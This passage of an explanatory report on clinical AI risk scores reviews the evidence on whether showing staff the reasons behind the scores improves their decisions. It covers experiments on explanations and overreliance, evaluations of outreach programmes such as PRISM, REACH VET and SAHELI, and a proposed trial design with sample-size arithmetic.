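| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate with the biased model than with no AI. With the sound model, the heatmaps were associated with another 1.5 points of accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

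Care managers might notice a bad reason more often than these clinicians did, because contact lists don't come with heatmaps, and a written reason such as "aged over 80" is easier to understand than a bright patch over a bone. But the clinicians could make their own diagnosis from the symptoms, blood tests and X-ray. A care manager has an incomplete record and no patient to examine, so she has less information for checking a wrong score.

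The trial also gave clinicians a better chance of finding the fault, because the explanation revealed it. The algorithm that predicted cost would have produced true and sensible reasons for every score, so its explanations would not have revealed its fault. A health system cannot expect clinicians to find a hidden fault like this if they often miss one that the explanation reveals.

### Why other experiments disagree

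The wider clinical evidence is mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies of whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two. With results this varied, a vendor could easily find a published study to support almost any claim about the effect of explanations. The count gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, so it doesn't show how big the average effect is.

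Studies disagree partly because they compare explanations with different baselines. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The prediction added 5.2 points, and the explanation added another 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last conditions would credit "explainable AI" with the full 6 points. The conditions followed one another, so practice could also account for some of the gain.

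Earlier work outside medicine has the same problem. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites Buçinca and colleagues (2020) and Bansal and colleagues (2021) among studies in which explanations increased accuracy, but those studies sometimes compared explanations with a prediction alone and sometimes with no help. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues used the more demanding comparison, a prediction alone. It found that explanations based on rules or on separate pieces of data often did not improve decisions beyond that, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026).

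A fair test of explanations in outreach compares a list that includes reasons with one that shows the same facts and scores without them. If a health system replaces an alphabetical list with a ranked list and adds reasons at the same time, it can't tell how much of any improvement came from the reasons.

Experiments also differ in whether the AI ever makes a mistake. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but all the diagnostic advice they received was correct. Anything that persuades people to agree with correct advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them think. The researchers acknowledge that the results could differ if the advice were wrong.

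Experiments on explanation format are easier to run, and they mostly find effects on trust and effort. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with a conversational AI. The clinicians trusted highlighted text most and found decision trees least tiring. The researchers detected no effect of format on accuracy, but with 22 participants they could have missed a moderate one.

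*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two explanation methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for format, which suggests that people mainly preferred text. A health system could therefore raise staff's trust in its contact list by rewriting a chart as a sentence, even if the sentence gave them no more information.

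The same caution applies to a study of 63 surgeons and physicians who made decisions about blood products before operations. Barbu and colleagues reported that explanations in a form suited to clinicians scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. This is a good reason to replace the charts on a care manager's screen with words, as hospital staff have also asked, but not to expect better choices of patient, because greater acceptance helps only when the advice is sound. The setting also differs, since a surgeon must decide about blood before operating, while a care manager can put off a call indefinitely.

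### When a language model writes the reasons

Marusich and colleagues tested written explanations on 320 members of the public. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation, and the others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

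The participants were not health workers, but like outreach staff, and unlike people making a diagnosis, they worked from a short row of data about a stranger who was not present. They also had a prediction that was right about 70% of the time.

Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and those who read mildly persuasive ones probably did too. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing, and these participants took longer to decide. Banning persuasive language from a summary would not remove the risk of overreliance, because neutral explanations increased reliance the most.

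Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason participants' accuracy had not risen when they followed a fairly accurate AI more often, which should have raised it. Participants who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot mistakes. Explanations weakened that ability by increasing reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The researchers did this analysis after the main one and call it exploratory, so another team should repeat it before the finding is treated as settled.

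The experiment may understate the problem for outreach. Participants learned the right answer after every case, so they could learn what kinds of mistakes the AI made. A care manager may wait a year to find out whether a patient goes into hospital, and if the patient doesn't, she cannot tell whether the call helped. But a nurse knows much more about illness than the participants knew about strangers' incomes, so she may be harder to mislead.

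Each participant saw equal numbers of cases with each outcome, but only 5% of the invented clinic's patients will have an unplanned admission. The language model also explained its own predictions, while on a contact list it would often be describing a separate model's score.

Nurses have tried tools of this kind, but mainly to give their opinions of them. *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care* describes an online study of a chat tool that used a language model to help explain a risk prediction. Of the 30 participants, 23 were nurses. Barbu and colleagues report that conversation helped participants understand the model and that links to scientific evidence helped them judge how far to trust it. The study aimed to measure trust and whether people could act on the explanations, but it does not show whether the explanations would have changed which patients the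 nurses chose.

### How a plausible reason can mislead

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their view. Reconsidering makes sense only if correct predictions tend to have more plausible explanations than wrong ones, but software can usually produce an explanation for either.

At the invented clinic, 60 of the 200 patients on the list will have an unplanned admission and 140 will not. Suppose that 90% of the patients in each group have a convincing reason beside their names, which makes 54 and 126 patients. Of these 180 patients, 30% will be admitted, the same share as on the whole list, so a convincing reason does not help the nurse predict who will be admitted. If only half of the 140 patients who will not be admitted had convincing reasons, 54 of the 124 patients with such reasons would be admitted,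 or 44%. A developer can make this comparison by asking staff to rate the reasons for old cases whose outcomes are known.

Some explanations help people notice mistakes. Two studies in the review of clinical decisions found that clinicians trusted and understood the AI less when it explained wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public read radiology reports. In some tasks, they corrected a wrong first answer after seeing the AI's explanation, even though the AI's answer was also wrong. The researchers argue that explanations can prompt people to reflect on their own judgment. Explanations may do the same for a care manager who has time to read the record, but they are less likely to help one who has 40 names to review in a morning.

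A reason can also mislead staff about what to do. If a nurse reads "lives alone" as the cause of a widow's risk, she may arrange company for her when the real problem is that the widow cannot afford her medicines. Most of the experiments would miss this mistake because they measure whether people accept a prediction, not whether they choose the right help. Luo and colleagues' plan is an exception, since care managers would record the interventions they intended to use. Medical training is not a complete defence. Clinicians know that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, yet heatmaps did little to stop them following the biased pneumonia model.

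Listing reasons for a risk score may also lead staff to miss facts that are not on the list. Choudhury and colleagues note that people who rely too heavily on decision support may look for less information themselves. Experiments that put every relevant fact on one screen can't measure this well. In practice, a care manager may have to open a long record to learn that a patient's husband died in March, and after reading three listed reasons she may think she has read enough. Researchers could test this by placing an important fact a few clicks away and counting how many people find it with and without explanations.

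Experiments that present one case at a time also cannot show how explanations affect whom staff choose when they can't call everyone. Suppose explanations make a nurse slightly more willing to call every patient on a list of 300, but she can make only 200 calls. Her greater willingness doesn't change whom she calls. Explanations change her choices when they make one patient look more deserving than another with the same score.

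For example, two patients might each have a 24% risk. The software explains the first score with "three emergency visits since June". Many small factors contributed to the second score, so the software explains it with "age, number of medicines and postcode". A nurse with one call left will probably choose the first patient. The explanations may have helped her if recent emergency visits suggest a problem she can solve. But if the second patient simply uses fewer services, or uses a hospital that doesn't share its records, the explanations give an advantage to the patient with the fuller record. None of these experiments tested this prediction, which is based on how lists work.

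### Deciding before seeing the score

One possible remedy is to make staff record a decision before they see the tool's advice. A nurse then has to review the record before the tool can influence her, and the software can compare her first and final judgments. None of the experiments described above tested this. Luo and colleagues planned to record a decision before the explanation appeared, but the care managers would already have seen the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' unaided accuracy, but on different patients from the ones the AI assessed.

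The remedy is harder to use with a contact list than with a diagnosis. A patient's presence on the list already reveals that the score is high, so hiding the "24%" would not make the nurse's first judgment independent. The clinic could instead mix listed patients with others from below the cut-off and ask her to choose whom to contact without knowing which were listed. This would also show whether she would have picked any patients the tool left out.

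Reviewing every patient's record this way would take too long. At ten minutes each, 200 records would take more than 33 hours, and a sample of 20 would take a little over three. A clinic could review such a sample every month and use the results to check both the tool and the staff's habit of agreeing with it.

Other remedies have some support from experiments outside outreach:

| Remedy | Evidence | Difficulty for a contact list |
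|---|---|---|
| Show how uncertain the prediction is | An experiment by Marusich and colleagues in 2024 found better decisions than with the prediction alone | Staff may confuse uncertainty about the score with the patient's risk |
| Keep a warning on the screen | Bo and colleagues (2025) found that permanent disclaimers tended to improve reliance on a language model | The Dutch clinicians expected people to ignore them |
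| Tell staff when the advice was wrong | Nurses in the 2026 experiment received this feedback after every case | Outcomes can take a year to appear |

Marusich and colleagues summarise the first two experiments. Bo and colleagues used reasoning questions from a law school entrance test. They also found that some other interventions reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. Slower decisions may be acceptable when choosing patients for a programme that costs $5,000 a year per place, but not when choosing whom to give a 20-second reminder call.

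The evidence on feedback is weaker. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants were told after each answer whether the advice had been correct, and they gained or lost points. Their trust fell by about half a point over the 21 cases, though in only one of the two sets. Participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Because everyone received feedback, the experiment cannot show whether feedback reduced over-reliance. Feedback on a contact list would have to come from checks that staff can make quickly, such as whether the emergency visits belonged to the patient.

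Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

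These radiologists were judging an image, and the study did not test explanations. But an outreach service could easily recreate the study's opening by training staff on ten patients chosen because their scores are obviously right. Including some wrong scores from the start would be safer, especially for new staff. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that junior colleagues need explanations more than senior ones do. Junior staff may also be the least able to reject a bad explanation.

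### A test that a health system could run

A health system could test its explanations on old records before showing them to staff. It could take the records of 100 patients from two years ago, half above the cut-off and half below, remove the names, and ask each care manager to choose 20 patients to call. One randomly selected group would see the facts in the record, a second would also see the scores, and a third would see the facts, the scores and the reasons for the scores.

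Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the reasons. For each group, the health system should count how many of the chosen patients later had an unplanned admission and how many were below the cut-off. It should also plant a few errors, such as another person's emergency visits in a patient's record, and count how many each group catches. If the third group catches fewer errors than the second, the explanations have increased over-reliance, even if staff say they like them.

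The test needs many care managers, because one person's 20 choices are too few to tell a real difference from chance. Ten care managers in each group would make 200 choices per group, but many of those choices would be of the same patients, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. A small clinic would have to run the test jointly with other clinics that use the same tool.

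## What happened when outreach programmes used these lists

A contact list affects patients only through what staff do with it. In real programmes, some staff have accepted every name, some have rejected most of them, and some have printed the list once to qualify for a payment and never opened it again.

### When clinicians overrule the list

In the Massachusetts network, clinicians decided whether each listed patient was really at high risk and whether a care programme would help. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* found that the share of listed patients whom clinicians judged to be at high risk ranged from 36% to 99% across practices, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

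Illness and hospital use strongly influenced the first decision. Clinicians agreed that 91.5% of patients with two or more hospital stays in the past year were at high risk. Illness and hospital use mattered much less in the second decision, when clinicians favoured older patients, people from poorer areas and those who had not used hospice care. Clinicians were also more likely to rate patients as high-risk if they had known them for less time. A doctor who has known a patient for years may know about support at home, or may overlook risks they have grown used to.

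Many practices did not appear to choose between patients. The researchers analysed 35 practices and excluded 44 others that had given the same answer for every listed patient. The excluded practices had only about 18 names each, so some may have read the list and agreed with all of it.

All the practices received the same kind of reasons for each listing but made very different decisions. The study had no comparison group without these reasons, and nobody checked what happened to the patients clinicians rejected, so it shows that practices were inconsistent but not which ones chose well.

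### The Welsh tool that was followed by more admissions

PRISM is a risk tool that the Welsh government commissioned for general practices. It uses 37 pieces of data to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year, then sorts patients into four bands. *Predictive risk stratification model*, the protocol for a trial of the tool, describes the planned care for each band, from individual case management for patients at highest risk to prevention for those at lowest risk.

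In *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) report results for 32 practices and 230,099 patients. In their stepped-wedge design, every practice eventually got the tool, but in random order, so practices still waiting served as the comparison.

Emergency admissions rose by a reported 1%. The adjusted increase was about five admissions per 1,000 patients per year, or 3% of the average before the tool was introduced. The reported 1% is lower because the researchers added one to each patient's admission rate before taking logarithms. The cost of care rose by £76 per patient per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), and deaths did not change.

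The results for the patients at highest risk are harder to interpret. Snooks and colleagues conclude that admissions increased more for patients at higher predicted risk. Their logarithmic analysis supports this, but the adjusted average number of admissions fell slightly in the top two risk bands. Logarithms give less weight to the few patients with very many admissions, so most high-risk patients may have been admitted a little more often while those few were admitted less.

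The 80% of patients in the lowest risk band accounted for roughly three-fifths of the extra cost, although practices reviewed hardly any of them. Reviewing high-risk patients may have left GPs less time for everyone else. A general rise in costs that the analysis did not fully remove would produce the same pattern.

The trial also reports better physical quality of life. However, in its figures the patients at lowest risk have the worst physical scores and those at highest risk have the best, so the scale may be reversed.

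Staff barely used the PRISM software, logging in 260 times in total, or about eight times per practice. Most practices printed a list to meet the conditions of a government payment for reviewing high-risk patients. Practices did not have to do these reviews until they had PRISM, so the trial tested the tool and the paid reviews together. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, interviewed staff at 18 of the practices. By the end, only two were still using PRISM after sending in their paperwork.

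PRISM gave GPs risk scores but few reasons for them. One GP with 53 patients on the list wanted to know why each was there, but had to look up much of that information by hand because the tool was not connected to the practice's records. Another GP described inviting listed patients in to plan their care, then admitting some to hospital because they looked unwell.

That account suggests how a list can increase admissions. Some of these patients may have needed hospital care, although the trial counted every admission against the tool. GPs also had few alternatives to hospital, because a plan to give them more access to community teams fell through. Better explanations of the risk scores might have helped GPs find a treatable problem sooner, but they would still have needed a nurse to treat it at home.

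### A list with staff to work through it

UCLA Health also used a stepped-wedge design, at 48 clinics in southern California, but it gave the list to staff whose job included calling the patients. Nurses and social workers took the highest-risk patients, coordinators took those in the next risk band, and front-desk staff took patients whose risk seemed to be rising. They aimed to contact each patient at least once a quarter.

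*Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* reports a 27% drop in potentially preventable admissions among 3,007 patients in the two higher bands (95% confidence interval 6% to 44%). The "potentially preventable" category included almost all admissions except those for injuries and childbirth. Admissions of all kinds fell by 19% and emergency visits by 15%, but chance could explain either drop.

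The clinics started in only four groups, and the pandemic reached California soon after the third group began. The pandemic also affected the comparison clinics, but if patients avoided hospital more in some areas than in others, the difference could look like an effect of the programme.

The front-desk staff had concrete tasks, such as rebooking missed appointments and following up open referrals. Their patients had 30% fewer admissions and 42% fewer emergency visits than comparison patients. These figures are less reliable than those for the higher bands because patients qualified for this group only if they had almost no hospital use, so their earlier rates were not useful for comparison.

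The nurses read each patient's full record and found out the doctor's plan before acting. The article describes this work in detail but does not mention any reasons shown beside the scores. The trial compared a complete programme with earlier care, so its results cannot show how much of any benefit came from the ranking and how much from the regular calls.

### Ranking women by what a call would change

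The Indian maternal-health programme SAHELI ranks women by the expected effect of a call from a health worker. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening. Health workers can phone to encourage them to keep listening. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) puts enrolment at 200,000 women and capacity at 1,000 calls a week, so calling everyone once would take almost four years.

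SAHELI uses a restless multi-armed bandit. In the method's simplest form, each woman is either listening or not, and the software estimates her chance of listening next week with and without a call. "Restless" means that women can start or stop listening even when nobody calls them. Suppose one woman has a 5% chance without a call and 8% with one, while another has a 50% chance without and 75% with. A list sorted by risk would put the first woman at the top, but SAHELI would put the second there, because a call raises her chance by 25 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first. The full calculation also counts later weeks, since a woman who starts listening again may continue.

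*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compared three groups of women in ARMMAN's programme. One group received only the usual service. In the second, staff also called about 225 women a week whom the algorithm had chosen. In the third, staff made a similar number of extra calls but worked through the women in turn. The difference between the first two groups combines the effects of the calls and the ranking. Comparing the second and third groups measures the effect of the ranking, but not of any explanation.

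*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) reports that researchers had always judged the programme by whether women listened. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) covers five years of work, including live use since April 2022 that reached more than 350,000 mothers. It concludes that health behaviours improved too. That conclusion is the project's own assessment, and better habits do not guarantee better health. It is unclear whether the health workers see why the software chose a particular woman.

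### The veterans' suicide-prevention list

The US veterans' programme, REACH VET, gives staff the names of veterans and a set of tasks. Its dashboard tracks whether staff have assigned a clinician, reviewed the veteran's care and tried to make contact, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The clinician has to tell the veteran about the increased statistical risk. For the version that went into use in 2017, developers cut the model's inputs from 381 to 61, which include past suicide attempts and psychiatric diagnoses. It is unclear whether the dashboard shows which inputs put a particular veteran on the list.

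Officials at all seven facilities in GAO's review said they already knew most of the listed veterans. Yet about 76% of the veterans had no earlier warning of high suicide risk on their records. This may be because staff knew some of them only as medical patients. One official gave the example of people newly diagnosed with cancer who were often in hospital but had no mental health care.

Many veterans also appear on the list repeatedly. Of 351,234 listings between February 2017 and June 2021, 72% were for people whom the model had listed before, and more than 1,400 people appeared over 20 times. A clinician who sees a name for the twentieth time probably needs to know what has changed since last month more than why the score is high.

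Staff have become better at reaching people. By September 2021, they tried to contact 99% of listed veterans and reached 89% of those, according to McCarthy's slides in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

The programme's effect on suicide attempts is hard to measure because people often join the list at their worst moment and then improve without extra help. McCarthy and colleagues allowed for this by comparing four groups. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded attempt changed between the six months before they entered their risk group and the six months after.

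| | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% of risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

The estimated effect of the programme is the difference between the two rows, 2 percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex increased it to 5 points, a surprisingly large change given that the groups were similar in both, so 2 points may be the safer figure. Listed veterans also missed fewer appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis.

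Researchers have found no reduction in deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed veterans for up to two years. They estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide at two years, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. Harris and colleagues found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths, so even a large effect on listed veterans would hardly change the total number of suicides.

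Critics have also objected to the model's inputs. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) describes an investigation by the Fuller Project, a news organisation, which found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. Using race and sex may make predictions more accurate, but the list has a fixed length, so extra weight for white men can push other people off it. A tool-level explanation can reveal this problem because race and sex were inputs to the model, whereas race was not an input to the algorithm that predicted cost.

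A second version, which McCarthy dates to June 2025, added military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. The studies of attempts and deaths cover only the earlier version, so they cannot show whether the change helped women.

Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive that a different model aimed at recently hospitalised veterans could, with the same effort, find three times as many of those who later die by suicide. If he is right, changing which patients the programme scores could matter more than improving the display.

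### Comparisons that make outreach look better or worse than it is

In one US insurer's heart failure programme, unusually, the nurses who made the calls did not know which patients an algorithm had picked. *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) compared 1,592 patients chosen by the algorithm with 1,592 whom the nurses called for other reasons, matched on age, sex and current illness.

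In the following year, patients selected by the algorithm were about 3 percentage points less likely to go into hospital and 4 points less likely to visit an emergency department. Total spending did not clearly differ. The study used a significance threshold of P < 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05, and the result for hospital admissions met only the looser threshold.

The figures for patients whom nobody called show how far matching can fail. High-risk patients who received a call cost $27,308 on average over the next year, while supposedly similar patients who received no call cost $18,065. A series of nurse calls is very unlikely to have added $9,000, so the called patients were probably sicker in ways that the matching missed. The two groups in the main comparison, both of which nurses called, could also have had hidden differences.

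A North Carolina evaluation, *Effectiveness of Care Management for Reducing ED Utilization* (Jackson, Phuyal and Nuthalapati, 2026), has a more obvious problem. Among Medicaid patients who had visited an emergency department, it compared 3,153 whom staff reached within three days with 43,787 whom nobody tried to contact. It left out patients whom staff had tried and failed to reach in that time.

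Suppose staff try to call 100 people and reach 60, and the calls have no effect. Of the people they reach, 30% return to the emergency department, compared with 60% of those they don't, perhaps because the second group has unstable housing or no working phone. A similar group that nobody called would include both kinds of people, so 42% of them would return. Comparing 30% with 42% would make the calls seem to prevent more than a quarter of returns. Counting all 100 people staff tried to call would give a return rate of 42% in both groups.

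The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the patients staff reached were sicker and had more past emergency visits. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for this with a risk score, but a score based on past care cannot fully account for whether someone answers the phone.

The score's developers estimate that staff prevented one emergency visit for every five patients they managed in the highest-risk group. The developers converted return visits over 90 days into yearly rates. If the estimate uses those rates, staff would have to manage about 20 patients to prevent one visit in 90 days. The developers built the score after the programme year ended, so staff had neither the score nor any reasons for it.

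### A trial that would isolate the reasons

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of explaining a score to staff.

| Programme | What differed between the groups | Reasons staff saw for each name |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts practices | No planned difference | Conditions, hospital use and scores |
| PRISM | Tool, training and paid reviews | A score; GPs had to look up many of the reasons |
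| UCLA Health | Ranked list and regular outreach | None mentioned |
| SAHELI field study | Extra calls, and how staff chose whom to call | Unclear |
| REACH VET | The whole programme | Unclear |
| Heart failure | How the insurer chose patients | Nurses did not know whether the algorithm had chosen the patient |
| North Carolina | Whether staff reached the patient | None from the later score |

The MetroHealth trial tested reminder calls, so it does not show whether giving staff the reasons for a risk score helps. Experiments with written cases measured decisions but not patients' health. A new trial could test the effect of the reasons alone by keeping everything else the same. Each outreach team would get enough staff for 200 calls and a list of 300 patients, with each patient's risk score and dated facts from the record. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also see the reasons for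 each score. The list has to be longer than the number of calls; otherwise the reasons could not change who gets a call.

The health system should assign whole teams to one version, because a nurse who has seen the reasons for one patient may look for the same signs in the next. To avoid the error in the North Carolina comparison, it should count hospital admissions among all 300 listed patients, including those whom staff skipped or could not reach. It should also follow patients who are not on the list, since teams might neglect them while reading explanations, or might learn to spot people the model has missed. Staff in both groups should record a reason for every override.

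Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that, as at the invented clinic, 60 of the 200 patients a team calls would be admitted without help, and ordinary calls prevent one in five of these admissions. That leaves 48 patients admitted, or 24%. If the reasons improved the calls enough to prevent one in four, 45 patients would be admitted, or 22.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 12,400 called patients, or 62 teams, in each group.

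Patients of the same team also tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With a modest correlation of 0.01 between outcomes within a team, the number of patients needed rises by a factor of 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01, or about three. The trial would then need about 186 teams in each group, and more to allow for the 100 patients on each team's list who get no call.

Few health systems have that many teams, so several would have to run a trial together, perhaps with the vendor's help. A smaller trial could measure earlier steps, such as whether staff noticed another patient's data in the record, whom they chose to call, and whether they found a problem they could solve during the call. It should run for at least a year, since most of the Welsh practices stopped using their tool once they finished the reviews they were paid to do.
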